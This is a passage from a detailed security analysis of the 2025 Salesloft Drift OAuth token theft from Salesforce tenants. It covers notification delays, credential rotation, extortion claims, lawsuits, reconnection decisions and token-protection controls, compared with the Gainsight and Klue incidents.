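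Customers who read only the first notice from PagerDuty, Brightcove or Zscaler would have underestimated their exposure. It was safer to replace any credential ever sent to an affected supplier's support team than to wait for the supplier to find it in the stolen records.

### When the victims heard

Salesforce and Salesloft notified victims on different dates. Nudge Security, which tracks the online services its clients use, collected victims' statements in *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*. Salesforce told HackerOne, BeyondTrust and Rubrik on 22 August, two days after the revocation, and JFrog on 23 August. Toast, which makes restaurant software, discovered on 26 August that the attackers had searched its tenant between 12 and 15 August. Pantheon, a web-hosting company that lost data on the same dates, learned of it on 28 August.

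These dates are hard to reconcile with Salesloft's 25 August statement, reported by CyberScoop, that it had notified all affected customers. The notices may have gone to whoever managed Drift, often someone in marketing, and reached the security team late. Salesloft may also have found more victims after the statement. Neither company has published a list of the notices it sent, so outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is correct.

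On 20 August, Salesloft told PagerDuty only that Drift had a "potential security issue". Three days later, it said that the attackers had abused the connection to Salesforce and exposed PagerDuty's support data. Salesloft could have used the first message to advise customers to assume that the attackers had read their support cases, and to replace any credentials in them. This would have alarmed some companies that had lost nothing, but it would have given victims like PagerDuty three more days to replace their credentials.

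The affected companies' own customers waited longer to be notified. Fastly, which speeds up the delivery of websites, said the last access to its data was on 18 August. It began notifying customers 17 days later, on 4 September, after almost the same delay as Cloudflare.

### A procedure for finding and replacing the secrets

GTIG's advice and the victims' accounts together give a procedure that another company could follow:

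1. Obtain the attackers' queries. Companies with the right logs can read some of them directly, and others can request them from Salesforce through a support case.
2. Reconstruct the records that those queries could have returned, preferably from a backup made near the date of the theft. If the results are unrecoverable, as they were for Avalara, include every record that the queries might have matched.
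3. Search the text for secrets. Larsen and colleagues suggest searching for "AKIA", "snowflakecomputing.com", "password", "secret" and "key", and for the addresses of the company's own login pages. They also recommend running TruffleHog, the scanner that the attackers themselves used.
4. Rank the results by what each credential can open. A cloud administrator's key comes before a token that can only read data in a test system.
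5. Replace each credential and cancel the old one.
6. Check the logs of the system that each credential opens for unfamiliar use, from the day of the theft until the day of cancellation.
7. Tell the owner which credential the attackers may have, when they copied it and whether it still works.

The order suits credentials that the company issued. If a credential belongs to someone else, the company should tell the owner as soon as it finds the credential, because only the owner or the issuing service can cancel it. Checking for misuse first would only give the attackers more time to use it.

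Ranking credentials matters most when a search returns thousands of results. Cloudflare found 104 tokens and could replace each one as it found them. Ranking also requires knowing what access a credential gives. The company that issued the credential can look this up, but a supplier that found it in a support case usually cannot.

TruffleHog can test whether a credential still works by trying it on the service it belongs to. A company can reasonably do this with its own keys, but testing a customer's key means logging in to that customer's account. Mitiga's *ShinyHunters and UNC6395* recommends finding AWS keys that the attackers tested by searching AWS's activity log for a successful GetCallerIdentity request from TruffleHog, which looks up whose key it is. A supplier that tested a customer's AWS key with TruffleHog would create a false alarm by leaving the same entry in the customer's log.

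Finding no such request does not clear a key, because the attackers could have skipped the test and simply used it.

### What the search cannot find

Keyword searches miss passwords that people describe in ordinary sentences, such as "use the same login as last year with an exclamation mark". A search for "password" also misses the German *Passwort* and the Spanish *contraseña*. If a customer splits a credential across two messages, neither half matches the search pattern. Broad terms such as "key" match so much harmless text that tired reviewers may overlook the one result that matters.

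A search can also miss stolen secrets if the data has changed since the theft. If a support agent deleted a password from a case on 19 August, a search of the live system in September would not find it, though the attackers would have had it since the 17th. Companies that remove secrets from their cases before saving a copy create the same problem. They should save the copy first, then remove the secrets so that the next intruder does not find them.

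Workday searched all its cases, although it had concluded that the attackers reached only a small subset of its Salesforce data. A wider search takes longer but does not depend on knowing exactly which records were stolen.

A company cannot find every exposed secret by searching its own records. The Cloudflare token that the attackers tested on 9 August may have come from another Drift customer's records, according to Cloudflare. If so, a Cloudflare customer had given it to a different supplier, and Cloudflare could not have found it by searching its own support cases. That token was invalid, but other suppliers' records may have held working ones. Cloudflare therefore advised organisations to replace any credentials they had sent to any supplier in a support case.

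Elastic could warn the customers whose credentials it found in its exposed mailbox, but the customers still had to change them. None of the companies has published how many customers acted on its notice, so outsiders don't know how many stolen credentials still work.

### What "over 700" counts

GTIG has not published the list behind Austin Larsen's figure of over 700 possible victims, or explained how it compiled the list. The figure refers to organisations, not people or stolen records, and does not appear to include the customers whose secrets were in those organisations' cases.

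It also dates from 26 August, two days before GTIG confirmed the theft of Drift Email tokens, so a company like Elastic, whose Salesforce tenant was untouched, may be missing from it.

Salesforce's description of a "small number of customers" does not necessarily contradict Larsen. Salesforce has about 150,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025), and 700 would be just under 0.5 per cent of them. Many of those 700 companies still hold data about thousands of others.

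SecurityWeek noted that Salesloft did not say how many companies were affected when it published its findings. Nudge Security's list names 31 companies, fewer than one in twenty of Larsen's total, and omits Brightcove. More than a dozen of those listed are security companies, whose customers ask about breaches and whose reputations depend on the answers. Other victims may have stayed silent because they lost little, had no legal duty to disclose the theft, or never found out about it.

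A list of Drift's current customers would not identify every victim either. SpyCloud, which helps companies find stolen login data, had stopped using Drift before the theft but still lost customer records, according to SecurityWeek's report on the security companies affected. *Salesloft says Drift customer data thefts linked to March GitHub account hack*, a news report from September, mistakenly includes Google among the breached Salesloft customers. Google said it had never been a Drift customer.

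### Extortion and later intrusions

In late August, less than three weeks after the first theft, McLellan told CyberScoop that Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in any of its current investigations. Claims of misuse began to accumulate after that.

In October 2025, Krebs on Security reported threats to extort victims of the Drift theft, made under the name Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. No independent party has confirmed ShinyHunters' earlier claim to hold 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. That claim averages about two million records per company, but a record may be a contact, a case or a sales opportunity, so even an accurate total would be a poor measure of how many people the theft affected.

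Replacing credentials stops the attackers from gaining further access, but they can still publish the names, phone numbers and conversations they already have.

In January 2026 Grubhub, an American food-delivery company, confirmed that intruders had downloaded data from some of its systems but said they had not obtained financial information or order histories. BleepingComputer's unnamed sources, as relayed by SC Media, said the intruders had used credentials stolen in the Drift attacks and that ShinyHunters was demanding payment in Bitcoin. Grubhub has not publicly confirmed either point.

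The extortion reportedly covered Salesforce records stolen in February 2025 and newer records from Zendesk, Grubhub's customer support system. The Salesforce records cannot have come from the Drift theft, because the attackers did not enter Salesloft's GitHub account until March 2025. Only the Zendesk intrusion could have depended on Drift credentials. Salesforce Ben suggested that Grubhub might be one of the 760 companies the attackers claimed as victims. But even if Grubhub never used Drift, the attackers could have found one of its credentials in a supplier's support case.

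In March 2026, Telus Digital, a Canadian company that runs call centres and support services for other companies, confirmed that hackers had entered some of its systems. ShinyHunters said it had found Telus Digital's Google Cloud credentials in the Drift data and used them to steal a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Reporters examined samples, which support the claim that data was stolen but not the claimed amount or the group's account of how it got in. Telus Digital rejected a demand for $65 million, according to SC Media's *Telus Digital affirms hack following ShinyHunters assertions*.

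If the group's account is true, a credential stolen in August 2025 still worked months later. That is plausible because many cloud keys don't expire, and GTIG's suggested search terms included specific strings for AWS and Snowflake but not for Google Cloud. A search for "key" should still have found a typical Google key file, along with many other results.

The group also has a reason to invent the connection, because companies that lost data through Drift may be more willing to pay if they believe their own secrets could be exploited next. ShinyHunters made the same kind of claim about Gainsight in November 2025. Telus Digital's investigators could check whether the connection is real by identifying the credential the intruders used and which suppliers had ever received it, but the company has not published such a finding.

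### The lawsuits

The clearest case about the Drift theft names Salesloft and AppFolio, which makes software for property managers. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, reported on 14 October that plaintiffs had filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Georgia. They allege that a breach in August exposed the personal information of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's real-estate customers. These people may never have heard of AppFolio or Drift. If the allegation is right, one company in Larsen's count could represent tens of thousands of affected people.

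Most of the known litigation against Salesforce concerns other thefts. According to Levine (2026), *Salesforce Data Breach Class Action*, suits filed by September 2025 named both Salesforce and companies such as TransUnion, Allianz Life and Farmers Insurance, whose data ShinyHunters had obtained by deceiving employees over the phone. The Farmers suit alleges a breach in March 2025, months before the attackers used Drift's tokens, but TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued* reported it alongside the Drift theft, which could suggest a connection.

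The plaintiffs argue that Salesforce should have protected its platform better. Salesforce replies that its platform was not compromised and that the thefts did not involve any known flaw in its technology. For the Drift theft, the public evidence supports Salesforce on both points, because the attackers used valid tokens stolen from another company. That evidence does not settle whether Salesforce should have noticed sooner that one application was exporting data from so many tenants.

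Levine reports that in December 2025 a judicial panel refused to combine the cases against the many defendants into one broad proceeding. A consolidated class action against Salesforce, *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*, continues in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco. The docket shows that Salesforce asked the judge on 22 May 2026 to dismiss the complaint and that a hearing is set for 29 October. The court has not published a summary of the case, so it is unclear whether the complaint covers the Drift theft as well as the phone-based thefts.

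## Deciding when to reconnect Salesloft and Drift

On 7 September 2025 Salesforce let Salesloft's main product reconnect but kept Drift blocked. Nine days later Salesloft brought Drift back online without its Salesforce connection. Reconnecting a product too early can give the same attackers new tokens, which was the danger in Salesloft's instruction of 20 August, but waiting longer than necessary leaves customers without tools they pay for.

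A platform or a customer facing this decision needs answers to four questions:

- Is the attacker out of the supplier's systems? If not, new tokens are as exposed as the old ones were.
- Has the supplier replaced every credential the attacker could have copied, including its own passwords and cloud keys? A single overlooked credential may let the attacker back in.
- Is the product separate from the one the attacker broke into? Products with the same owner may share servers, staff accounts or code.
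- Who checked the answers? A supplier wants its product back in use, and Salesloft had already been wrong once about which customers were at risk.

### Salesloft's main product, 7 September

Salesforce announced at 17:51 UTC that it had re-enabled its integrations with Salesloft's products, "with the exception of any Drift app". It said it had relied on Salesloft's remedial work, which Mandiant had independently validated.

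Clari/Salesloft had published Mandiant's first findings the day before. Mandiant had found only limited reconnaissance in the main product's environment and verified that the product's application and infrastructure were technically separate from Drift's. Salesloft had also replaced credentials in that environment and searched it for traces of the attackers and found none. It took the findings as evidence that the incident was contained.

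Salesforce therefore had some evidence on all four questions, though the evidence that Drift was separate from Salesloft's main product was incomplete. The attackers got in through Salesloft's GitHub account, and Salesloft has not said whether the repositories they downloaded held code for both products. An intruder who can change code or workflows in a shared code store might reach both products, even if they run on separate servers. Mandiant's searches of the main product's production systems make it less likely that this happened, but Salesloft has not described how Mandiant tested the separation.

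After the reconnection, Salesloft posted a notice saying it was still working to confirm how the incident had happened.

Salesforce's decision was still reasonable. No one had reported a theft through the main product, and the block was disrupting customers' work every day. On 28 August Salesforce had only Salesloft's assurance that the product was safe, but by 7 September an outside firm, Mandiant, had examined it. Salesloft had hired Mandiant and chose what to publish, so a review commissioned by Salesforce would have been more independent. Salesforce may have seen more of Mandiant's evidence than the public did.

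Some customers could easily have thought that Drift was working with Salesforce again. Dynatrace, a software-monitoring company that lost data in the theft, wrote that Salesloft and Salesforce had disabled "the compromised connections" and that, as of 7 September, Salesloft had told it "the connections" were back. It did not mention that Drift was still blocked. Cybersecurity Dive corrected its headline and story on the same point.

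### Reconciling ten days of separate records

After the block was lifted, Salesloft kept each customer's data synchronisation switched off until its support staff had contacted the customer and helped to reconcile the records.

Salesloft and Salesforce had both kept running while they were disconnected, so each contained changes that the other lacked. Salesloft's users had sent emails and made calls that were not recorded in Salesforce. The same contact could also differ between the two systems if a salesperson had corrected a phone number in one and a colleague had changed it in the other. Switching synchronisation back on without checking could have overwritten the newer entry.

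Salesloft's workaround added to the work of reconnecting. It had advised customers to import contacts from files while Salesforce was unavailable, but they could not link those records to Salesforce until the connection returned. Someone then had to match each one to an existing Salesforce record or risk creating a duplicate.

Automatic rules were another reason to reconnect carefully. Rules that depended on Salesforce updates had not run during the break, and ten days of changes arriving at once could have set off many of them, for example sending a sales email to someone who had already bought the product.

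Salesloft published step-by-step instructions and offered a webinar, *Restoring Your Salesforce Sync*, which did not cover Drift. The company has not published how many customers needed help or when the last of them finished.

Salesloft marked the Salesforce incident as resolved on its status page on 29 October, 52 days after the connection returned, and gave no reason for the date. According to Pingoru's *Salesloft Outage History*, a third-party copy of the status page, Salesloft closed an unrelated incident about duplicate emails in the same minute. That incident had been awaiting closure since July. Someone was most likely tidying up old entries, so the date does not establish when the work ended.

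Salesloft was equally slow to close its entry about Drift being offline. The entry stayed open until 14 November, almost two months after Drift came back, even though Salesloft had reported in October that an AWS outage was disrupting Drift's service. An assessor who relied on the closing dates would overestimate both interruptions by many weeks.

### Drift's return on 16 September

Salesloft brought Drift back after eleven days offline. The case for reopening it depended on whether Salesloft had removed the attackers and replaced the credentials they could have taken. Separation between the Salesloft and Drift platforms was no reassurance about Drift, because the attackers had broken into Drift itself.

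Clari/Salesloft said it had replaced customers' OAuth tokens, employees' passwords and other application secrets while Drift was offline. It had also improved its logging, strengthened login for privileged users, shortened sessions on internal systems and reduced users' permissions. Before reopening Drift, it tested some of the systems over a weekend and warned customers to ignore any automatic messages.

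Customers first got back website chat and reporting, and Salesloft then restored connections to other products in stages. This order was sensible because a chat window with few connections gives an intruder much less to steal. Later the same week, Salesloft announced that many integrations were already online, but did not name them.

Mandiant did not finish its investigation and remediation work until 30 September, up to two weeks after Salesloft began putting working credentials for customers' other systems back into Drift.

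The overlap may matter less than it appears to from the dates. By 6 September Mandiant had moved on to what Salesloft called a "forensic quality assurance review", so it may have completed most of the investigation before Drift returned. Salesloft also knew far more than it did on 20 August, when it first asked customers to reconnect Drift.

Salesloft could have reopened the chat on 16 September and held back the integrations for another two weeks. Customers would have had to copy some information by hand, but Drift would have held fewer credentials while Mandiant finished checking. If Mandiant had already approved the integrations individually, Salesloft could have published that approval when it restored them. Its public notice of the relaunch did not mention Mandiant.

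No source reports a theft through the restored integrations.

### The remedial work and what outsiders cannot check

In its final summary, Clari/Salesloft said that Mandiant had found no continuing compromise of Drift and had verified the remedial work. The summary listed the work under three headings.

| Area | Work that Salesloft reports | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Drift application | Replaced credentials; isolated the points where Drift connects to other products; reviewed the application's design; searched for vulnerabilities in the code | What the search found, whether Salesloft fixed it all, and how Drift now stores customers' tokens |
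| Drift's AWS environment | "Locked down" the environment; reviewed network rules, user roles and permissions; worked on the security of containers, the packages in which software runs; improved logging and monitoring | What the lockdown involved, which AWS accounts the work covered, and which credential had let the attackers in |
| GitHub | Ended access by personal access tokens and outside collaborators; replaced secrets found in code; added tools to keep new ones out; reviewed privileged access; checked reports on the outside code that Salesloft uses | How the attackers first got in, and whether Salesloft has put all of Mandiant's further recommendations into effect |

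Some of these measures have a clear result. Blocking the use of personal access tokens to reach Salesloft's code means that a thief can't get to the code with a stolen one. Replacing the secrets in the code makes the attackers' copies useless if Salesloft found every secret and cancelled the old versions.

Other entries name only a review. A customer can learn from "Critical Vulnerability Identification" that someone looked for serious flaws, but not how many there were or whether they are gone. Mandiant also provided a "GitHub Hardening Playbook", a set of instructions for making the account more secure, but Salesloft has not said how much of it is in place. Mandiant's verification may cover these points, but outsiders have only Salesloft's short summary of it.

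Customers still don't know whether an intruder could again copy every customer's tokens at once. This is the most important gap, because one intrusion into the token store exposed hundreds of companies. "Isolated Integration Points" may mean that Salesloft moved the tokens away from the rest of Drift, or only that it tightened network rules.

The finding of no continuing compromise also depends on what the logs recorded. Salesloft said its analysis covered "available logs", and it improved Drift's logging during the clean-up, which both suggest that the older logs may have had gaps. An intruder whose activity was not logged could have escaped notice, although replacing credentials and restricting access would have made it harder to keep access.

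It is unclear how much of the listed work was complete when Drift reopened. Salesloft mentioned new credentials, better logging and tighter access in its relaunch notice, but not the search for vulnerabilities or the review of the application's design. Mandiant verified the work by 30 September, but Salesloft has not said when each item was completed.

A customer considering reconnection could ask Salesloft for the missing details in confidence. How Salesloft stores tokens should matter most, because it determines how much damage another break-in could do. If Salesloft declined to explain this, the customer could use the chat without connecting it to anything that holds sensitive records.

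### Drift since its return

Salesforce still had not reconnected Drift almost five months after Mandiant finished its final verification. In February 2026, Salesforce spokesman Allen Tsai told IT Brew that the company had re-enabled its integrations with Salesloft's technologies, except for any Drift app.

Salesforce has given no reason beyond its "continued response to the security incident" and has published no conditions for Drift's return. It may have wanted stronger evidence than Salesloft could offer, or Salesloft may have stopped asking. Keeping the block was the more cautious choice because the largest known thefts had gone through Drift's connection to Salesforce. But it also meant that customers could not save Drift conversations in Salesforce, which had been one of Drift's main uses.

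On 17 June 2026 Salesforce marked its advisory on the incident as resolved, without adding an announcement about Drift. The advisory's last update, from 7 September 2025, still describes Drift as disabled "until further notice", so closing the advisory is poor evidence that Salesforce lifted the block. For an administrator, asking Salesforce is safer than trying to connect, since a successful attempt would give Drift new tokens.

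It is less clear whether Google has restored Drift's connection to Workspace, which it disabled on 28 August 2025 without saying when it might restore it. Drift Email was running again by February 2026, when Salesloft took it down for just under two days of unplanned maintenance, according to Pingoru. The feature needs access to a mailbox, so at least one email provider was presumably accepting its connections, but that could have been Microsoft, whose Outlook service Drift Email also supported, rather than Google.

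Salesloft's owners have decided to retire Drift. 1mind (2026), a company that sells AI sales agents, described itself in January 2026 as Drift's "exclusive AI successor". The combined company, now called Clari + Salesloft, announced the "gradual sunset" of Drift on 6 March. It said it would refer existing customers to 1mind but gave no closing date.

Clari + Salesloft presented Drift's retirement as a move from older chat tools to more capable AI and did not mention the theft. Losing the Salesforce connection must have made Drift harder to sell, especially to companies that relied on Salesforce. But the company was also adopting a newer kind of product, and nothing it has published shows how much the theft influenced the decision.

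Drift was still in use in the autumn of 2026. Pingoru recorded that some customers could not see their conversations after logging in on 28 September, and that Salesloft reported the problem solved the next day. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft also added three more subprocessors, outside firms that handle customers' data on its behalf, for services that include Drift. The most recent of the three was 1mind.

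Customers who leave Drift should cancel its permissions and API keys in every product they connected to it, because closing the Drift account may not cancel them. Those who move to 1mind will have to decide again which systems to connect, and Mandiant's verification of Drift does not cover how 1mind stores its tokens.

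## Limiting what a stolen token can do before it is revoked

The attackers exported Cloudflare's support cases in less than four minutes. Nobody could have noticed the export, confirmed the theft and revoked the token in that time, so only a control already in place could have stopped it. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, also used Drift and had such a control. The attackers tried Okta's token but got no data.

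### Accepting tokens only from the vendor's addresses

A customer can configure Salesforce to accept an application's requests only from listed IP addresses. Requests from any other address fail, even with a valid token.

Okta had restricted access by IP address before the theft. After hearing about Drift, it searched its logs and found failed attempts to enter one of its Salesforce tenants with a Drift token. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempts failed because they came from an unauthorised address, and they matched the indicators that Google had published. In CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, described a "short burst of attempts" and suspected that a single script had worked through all the stolen tokens.

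This is the clearest test of a preventive control in the incident, because the attackers and the vendor were the same as in the successful thefts. Okta is the only source and has not published the log entries. Okta also sells access controls, though the one that worked here is a Salesforce feature.

The same restriction would have rejected every Salesforce request from the attackers that Cloudflare logged, beginning with the login on 12 August, because neither of their two servers belonged to Drift. Drift had already declared the addresses it used, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), so customers could have set up the restriction in advance.

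Few companies do this because it takes a lot of work. Bradbury spoke of "days and weeks" of testing and investigation, with help from every vendor involved. If a vendor moves to new servers without warning, the integration stops working. Okta also restricted its employees' access, which meant routing all their traffic through a private network with fixed exit addresses. A company that connected Drift through an employee's account would face a similar problem, because the list would have to admit both Drift and the employee.

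Administrators can also get the setting wrong. Salesforce normally checks a user's permitted IP addresses only at login and has a separate option to check them on every request. Without that option, Salesforce may never check the address of a thief who already holds a working access token.

### Binding a token to a key the thief lacks

An address list restricts where a token works. Cryptography can restrict who can use it. Fett (2023), in *OAuth DPoP*, sets out one method, whose name stands for "demonstrating proof of possession". Between Drift and Salesforce it would work as follows:

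1. Drift creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. When it asks for an access token, it includes a short message signed with that key.
2. Salesforce checks the signature and issues a token tied to the matching public key.
3. With each request, Drift sends the token and a newly signed message that names the request's method, address and time.
4. Salesforce rejects the request unless the signature matches the key to which it tied the token.

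A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature. Mutual TLS provides the same protection with a certificate that the application presents when it opens the encrypted connection. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends using one of these methods to protect access tokens.

DPoP and mutual TLS both need support from the platform and the vendor, so customers cannot switch them on by themselves. DPoP adds a signature to every request. Mutual TLS requires someone to renew certificates before they expire, and it can fail where a company's network equipment decrypts and re-encrypts traffic.

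Bradbury told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central problem in the Drift theft. That is right if the attackers had only access tokens, but it may be wrong if they also had refresh tokens and Drift's client secret. Whether they had those is still unknown.

The weakness is that DPoP ties refresh tokens, as well as access tokens, to a key only when the application runs on a user's own device and cannot keep a secret. The standard does not tie the refresh token of an application like Drift, which proves its identity to the platform, because the client secret is assumed to protect it already. A thief with both the refresh token and the client secret could create a new key pair and request an access token tied to it, and Salesforce would find every signature correct.

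To close this gap, the vendor can also authenticate with a private key, as Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend. It can keep that key in a service that signs messages but never releases the key, whereas a client secret in an environment variable is easy to copy. A customer who asks whether a vendor supports DPoP should therefore also ask how the vendor authenticates when it refreshes a token.

### Refresh-token rotation and shorter lifetimes

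With rotation, each refresh token works once. When Drift uses one, the platform cancels it and returns a new access token and a new refresh token. If the platform later receives the canceled token again, two parties have held it. The platform cannot determine which is the thief, so it cancels the grant, and the customer has to reconnect.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require token rotation or binding for applications that cannot keep a secret, so the requirement does not cover a server application like Drift, which has a client secret.

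Suppose Drift refreshed a grant every two hours. A thief who stole the current refresh token and the client secret could use them immediately, and the platform would detect the theft only when Drift next tried to refresh. That could give the thief nearly two hours, far longer than the Cloudflare export took. If the thief waited until after Drift's next refresh, the stolen token would no longer work. Rotation is therefore much more effective against stolen tokens saved for later than against those used right away.

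Refresh token rotation also causes failures. If Drift's server crashes before saving the new refresh token, it is left with a cancelled one. Two servers that refresh the same grant at the same time can set off a false alarm.

Short-lived access tokens have a similar limit. At Cloudflare, the attackers logged in, exported the cases and deleted the job in 4 minutes and 19 seconds, well within the 15-minute token lifetime that Salesforce has recommended. An attacker who couldn't refresh the token would also have to finish all reconnaissance in that time. That might have hindered the attackers at Cloudflare, who spread their reconnaissance over several days, but it would do little to slow a script that ran the same queries on every tenant.

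The lifetime of the whole grant matters more when a customer stops using a product. Sam Curry, chief information security officer at the security company Zscaler, told CyberScoop that Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July 2025 for unrelated reasons. It had left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it, and the attackers used the token in the meantime. Salesforce alerted Zscaler a week after the thefts ended. Zscaler revoked the token immediately, but Curry said this "didn't really matter by that point".

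Zscaler's caution was understandable, but the company could have blocked the connection in July and watched for anything that broke. If something did, an administrator could have lifted the block. Automatically expiring unused tokens would have been less certain to help, because the inactivity period might not have ended by mid-August and any use by the attackers would have restarted it.

### Narrower permissions, export limits and cleaner cases

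Other controls reduce what an application can take, whoever is using its token.

If the account Drift used at Cloudflare had lacked permission to read cases, the stolen token could not have exposed their text. The administrator has to set this limit on the account, because a Salesforce grant for general data access otherwise lets the application read whatever the user can read. Learning which records a product needs takes some testing, and a feature may fail weeks later when it first tries to read a record the administrator has hidden. A company that connects an application through a senior employee's account loses most of this protection.

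A company could limit how much data Drift can export, for example to a few thousand records a day. The administrator would have to raise the limit for the first synchronisation and for genuine bursts of traffic. A patient thief could stay below the limit, but each extra day would give the company another chance to notice the theft.

Companies can also keep credentials out of support cases by giving customers a separate upload page that deletes its contents after a few days, and by running a scanner that masks recognisable keys before a case is saved. This is less convenient for support engineers, and the scanner will miss passwords with no fixed format. But it would have reduced the harm that continued after the tokens were revoked, because attackers would have found fewer keys in the cases to use months later.

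These measures matter most if the thief can run commands on the vendor's own servers. His requests then come from the right address, and he can use the vendor's software to sign them even if he cannot copy the private key.

| Control | Thief has copied an access token | Thief also has the refresh token and client secret | Thief controls the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vendor's addresses accepted | Stops him | Stops him | No effect |
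| DPoP or mutual TLS | Stops him | Stops him only if the vendor also authenticates with a key he cannot copy | No effect |
| Refresh-token rotation | No effect | Ends his access when the platform sees a used token again | Little effect, since he can read each new token |
| 15-minute access tokens | Leaves him up to 15 minutes | No effect | No effect |
| No permission to read cases | Protects the cases | Protects the cases | Protects the cases |
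| Daily export limit | Slows him | Slows him | Slows him |
| No credentials in cases | Leaves no credentials to find there | Leaves no credentials to find there | Leaves no credentials to find there |

At Okta, the attackers evidently either did not try to send requests from Drift's own servers or tried and failed. IP address restrictions stopped the method they used, but a more determined group might have tried a different one.

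### Gainsight, November 2025

Three months after the Drift revocation, attackers entered Salesforce tenants using tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, which sells software that helps companies look after existing customers. On 19 November 2025 Salesforce told Gainsight that someone was using Gainsight's tokens from addresses that did not belong to the company, according to *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, by Gainsight's chief technology officer, Prem Parameswaran.

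Salesforce revoked all the active tokens that day, removed Gainsight's applications from AppExchange, and disabled the connection while it investigated. It published its advisory the same evening, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gainsight's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2025) dates Salesforce's alert to 21 November, but that must be a mistake, because Gainsight had hired Mandiant the day before.

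Sources disagree on when the theft began. Gainsight says the attackers tested about 250 tokens on 22 October and used the working ones between 16 and 19 November. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, reports that Salesforce confirmed unauthorised access from 23 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gainsight Cyber-Attack Affects More Salesforce Customers* reports that Salesforce's early indicators pointed to 8 November. The attackers therefore had 3, 11 or 27 days before the revocation, depending on which account is right.

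Salesforce could have detected the mass test of Gainsight tokens on 22 October, but it did not act until four weeks later. Each customer would have seen at most a few odd requests, while Salesforce could have seen hundreds of tokens in use from IP addresses Gainsight had not declared. Customers could have blocked the test themselves by restricting the tokens to the addresses that Gainsight, like Drift, had declared in advance. Okta also used Gainsight and reported no harm, but it did not report an attempt on its Gainsight token, so this is weaker evidence for address restrictions than its Drift case.

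On 20 November 2025 someone claiming to be behind the attack emailed Mandiant a file of 285 Gainsight tokens. Mandiant found that the tokens dated from October 2017 to August 2023. By late November only about 66 of them (23 per cent) still existed in Gainsight's systems. Gainsight concluded that the file was a snapshot from about August 2023.

That finding weakens ShinyHunters' claim that it got into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft. The Drift attackers began stealing customers' data in August 2025. If they had used a stolen secret to copy Gainsight's live token store that autumn, the file should have contained newer tokens. In Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), one security executive had already compared the incidents to "a Russian nesting doll" and described the link as fact.

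A link to the Drift theft is still possible, because a secret stolen through Drift could have given access to an old copy of the tokens outside Gainsight's current systems. Gainsight found no such copy in its systems or backups, and its logs went back only a year, so Mandiant could not establish where the tokens came from. Gainsight has an interest in an explanation that clears its current systems, but the tokens' creation dates are strong evidence for it if Mandiant read them correctly.

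The attackers' tools may also connect the two attacks. FINRA told firms to look for the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which also appeared in the Drift theft. The same people may have carried out both attacks, one group may have given its script to another, or an imitator may have copied the name, which Google had published in August. The shared name does not show where the tokens came from.

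The number of victims is also disputed. ShinyHunters claimed to have entered about 285 more Salesforce systems, according to Hackread's *ShinyHunters Breach Gainsight Apps on Salesforce, Claim Data from 1000 Firms*. The file held exactly 285 tokens, so the group may have counted tokens whether or not they worked. Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, said in late November that he knew of "only a handful" of customers with affected data (*Supporting Our Customers and Community*, 2025).

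A critic quoted by Salesforce Ben objected that when Salesforce quickly revoked Gainsight's tokens, it also deleted the records of which users had approved Gainsight, and that customers needed those records for their investigations. According to FINRA, Salesforce confirmed that its audit trail, event logs and API records remained intact. These accounts can both be true because the list of current approvals is separate from the logs. A platform could avoid the problem by saving that list for each customer before revoking tokens.

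### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells "battlecards", which tell salespeople how rival products compare with their own. On 11 June 2026 attackers used a GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' other systems. The code collected access and refresh tokens, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026).

Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reported that, according to Huntress, a security company and one of the victims, the attackers got in with an old credential for a prototype integration that Klue had abandoned. Both descriptions may refer to the same credential. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attackers had obtained it.

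Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) puts the first unusual activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue says it disabled the affected servers and the GitHub token and replaced its OAuth credentials that same morning. If that means morning in Vancouver, where Klue is based, the attackers had at most about 30 hours.

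The security company ReliaQuest found that the attackers extracted data for about 24 hours, including nearly 1,000 queries in one 15-minute burst, according to CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so the burst could have yielded up to two million records, and the per-request limit did almost nothing to slow the theft. A daily limit of 10,000 records for the application would have stopped the extraction after five full requests.

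Narrower permissions blocked part of the theft. Datadog found failed requests for tables that the Klue account had no permission to read. Others failed because the attackers requested too much at once. The failures also made the attackers easier to notice, since a working integration rarely requests tables it cannot read.

In some tenants the attackers logged in with refresh tokens, and Salesforce labelled those logins as such in its login records. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have locked the attackers out of those tenants. No Drift victim has published the same detail.

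It is less clear whether address restrictions would have worked. Klue confirmed that the attackers used four outside addresses, which a list restricting access to Klue's own addresses would have blocked. But Klue says Salesforce had seen suspicious activity "originating from Klue's API integration service". That could mean that some requests came from Klue's servers, in which case Salesforce would have accepted them despite the restrictions, or only that the requests used that service's tokens.

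The attackers' code ran inside the service that used the tokens. Encrypting the stored tokens would probably not have protected them, because the service had to decrypt them to use them.

### How the delays compare

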